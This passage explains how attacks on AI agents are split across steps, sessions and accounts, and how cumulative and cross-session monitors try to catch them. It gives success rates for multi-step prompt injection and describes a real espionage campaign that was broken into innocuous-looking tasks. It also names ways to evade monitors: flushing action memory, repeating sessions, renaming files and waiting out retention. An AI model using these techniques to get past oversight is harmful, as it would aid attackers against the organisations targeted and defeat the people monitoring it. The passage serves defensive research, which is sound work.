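Even with perfect records, splitting a fraudulent payment can change the outcome. When the first $4,800 payment arrives, no one can tell from the records whether two more will follow. The office must either let it through, and may lose $4,800 before the total reaches the limit, or hold back every small payment. A realistic aim is therefore to keep the total loss below a fixed amount, however the attacker divides it.

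Zhang and colleagues have not shown that AGATE achieves decomposition invariance. They say a proper test would keep the effect and policy fixed while varying the number of steps, the sessions and the wording of the data. Memory limits are one possible weakness. AGATE recognises repeats by checking a record of about 128 recent actions per session, so an attacker might be able to push an old action out of the record.

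### Attacks and monitors over many steps

An attacker can also split up the persuasion that leads an agent to cause harm. In AgentLAB, which has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, Jiang and colleagues compared a single planted message with a series of planted texts that led the agent to the harmful task through plausible intermediate steps. The series raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o.

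Defences designed for single messages had mixed results. Gradual persuasion by a dishonest user succeeded 59.8% of the time on GPT-5.1 without a filter on the user's messages and 55.4% of the time with one. But a classifier that looked for instructions in tool results cut the success rate of the planted series on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. Splitting an attack evidently doesn't help the attacker much if a filter can still recognise the pieces.

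In 2025 Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a lightweight monitor that rereads the accumulated requests each time a new one arrives. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested several versions of it alongside monitors of their own. Their split tasks had three to thirteen parts. They marked a "harm window" in each run, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carried out the final goal. They limited each monitor to false alarms in at most 10% of harmless runs.

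| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | First alarm inside the harm window | Prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole history, for harmful intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Accumulated requests and tool results (a 2025 version) | 94.9% | 26.1% | 22.0% |

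Reading the history helped the monitors catch split tasks, but most of their badly timed alarms came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step.

These figures probably overstate how well the monitors work. The same model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages, simulated the tools and served as the monitor in these results. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds using the test data. Choosing them beforehand lowered the share of well-timed alarms by about 12 percentage points on average. A false alarm rate of 10% would also be unmanageable in most offices, where attacks are rare.

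Rereading the history costs more as a task gets longer. If a task has k messages of m tokens (the units of text that a model processes), a monitor that reads each message once processes km tokens. A monitor that rereads everything after each message processes

m + 2m + … + km = mk(k + 1)/2.

A monitor that rereads the whole history after each new message processes 105,000 tokens over 20 messages of 500 tokens, compared with 10,000 if it reads each message once. Storing the results of earlier processing can reduce this computation, and so can keeping a short record of suspicious signs. Such a record may also work better. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

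### The espionage campaign

A monitor that reads only one conversation can't help if the attacker divides the work among many conversations. Anthropic described a real case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the operators pretended to be a security firm testing defences and that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation.

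The operators' software divided the campaign into small tasks that looked like defensive work, such as checking whether a set of credentials was valid, which a security tester might also request. Anthropic discovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). The case shows that real attackers use this technique, but it doesn't show how many other campaigns went unnoticed.

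### Linking sessions and accounts

Sessions are easiest to link when they share a user account. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts with a list of the parts that each kind of harmful project needs. After every session, a language model reads the agent's output and marks which parts the user has obtained. The system combines these marks across sessions with a logical "or", so a part stays marked once the user has it. It flags the user when the marked parts make up a set share of those needed for any project on the list.

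Applied to the Harrow fraud, the record might look like this:

```
                          add   enter   approve   pay
Session 1                  1      0        0       0
Session 2                  0      1        0       0
Session 3                  0      0        1       0
Session 4                  0      0        0       1
Combined record            1      1        1       1
```

An honest accounts agent would also fill all four columns every day, so an office would need a separate record for each supplier. The method suits cases where ordinary users rarely collect all the parts.

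On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct. A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, caught 72.0%. In a separate test, the researchers repeated one attack session 25 times to push other evidence out of the top 20. The third detector's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

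Magnet can detect only projects that an expert has broken down in advance, and the test covered just two kinds of harm. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker uses a single account. They suggested linking accounts by payment method, device and internet address, but did not test any of these.

Brown and colleagues link requests by their content, so their monitor doesn't need to know who owns an account. It works in four steps:

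1. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspiciousness.
2. Software turns the request and its context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system places the request in the group of earlier requests with the most similar vectors.
4. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together, even if they came from different accounts.

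In tests on simulated cyberattacks with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. The linked monitor added very little delay for about 99% of requests, because the last step rarely ran.

The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked spent two months trying to beat it, and found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack among several groups. Brown and colleagues then had the monitor check several nearby groups, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide.

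Detection can also start from the total effect. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes a method that first measures how far an overall result has moved from what was expected, then looks at which accounts took part. An accounts office could do this by noticing that maintenance spending is $58,800 above normal and then listing the suppliers that received the money. This would work even if the four companies had nothing visible in common, as long as the excess stood out from ordinary variation.

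### The costs of remembering and linking

Running totals need little storage. Daily totals for 1,000 suppliers over 30 days come to 30,000 numbers. Full conversations take much more space, and an attacker can wait until any retention period ends. A system can also give old evidence less weight. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes linking intrusions that share an identity or access key, with a score that falls as the gap between sessions grows, though the paper's system doesn't yet do this. Lowering the score over time would reduce false links, but it would also help an attacker who waits.

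The loss of privacy depends on what the records contain. A company already has to keep a record of its payments, so adding them up by supplier reveals little new. Linking the conversations people have with a public AI service is far more intrusive, because those conversations may cover their health, work and politics. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) warns of a similar problem with hidden marks that tie an AI system's output to an account. An authority with access to the marks and the list of accounts could use them for continuing surveillance.

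Links can also be wrong. Two honest suppliers may share an accountant's address, and hundreds of employees may share an internet address. False links become more common quickly as suppliers are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of suppliers. Among 1,000 suppliers there are 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in 10,000 would produce about 50 false links. If the office automatically blocked payments to linked suppliers, one dishonest supplier could stop payments to an innocent one. It is better to review weak links and block payments only on stronger evidence, such as a shared bank account that neither supplier can explain.

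Detection from linked evidence also comes late, because no one can recognise a pattern until several pieces of it have appeared. In one comparison with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the 1% of attacks that took longest to detect included at least 25.4 harmful steps before Brown and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. This is an improvement, but 25 steps may still be enough to finish an attack.

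### When later detection is enough

Finding a split fraud afterwards is enough if the office notices the pattern and responds while it can still reverse every piece. It can usually reverse false ledger entries if nobody has acted on them yet. It can rarely undo a data leak or a completed payment, so monthly reconciliation may reveal the twelve payments too late.

An office can sometimes delay payments long enough for a reviewer to spot a suspicious pattern. Suppose it holds payments to new suppliers for seven days and reviews the held payments twice a week. By the end of the first week, the reviewer would have seen four payments of $4,900, all to new suppliers and just under the limit, and could cancel them before any money left. But honest new suppliers would also wait a week longer for their first payment.
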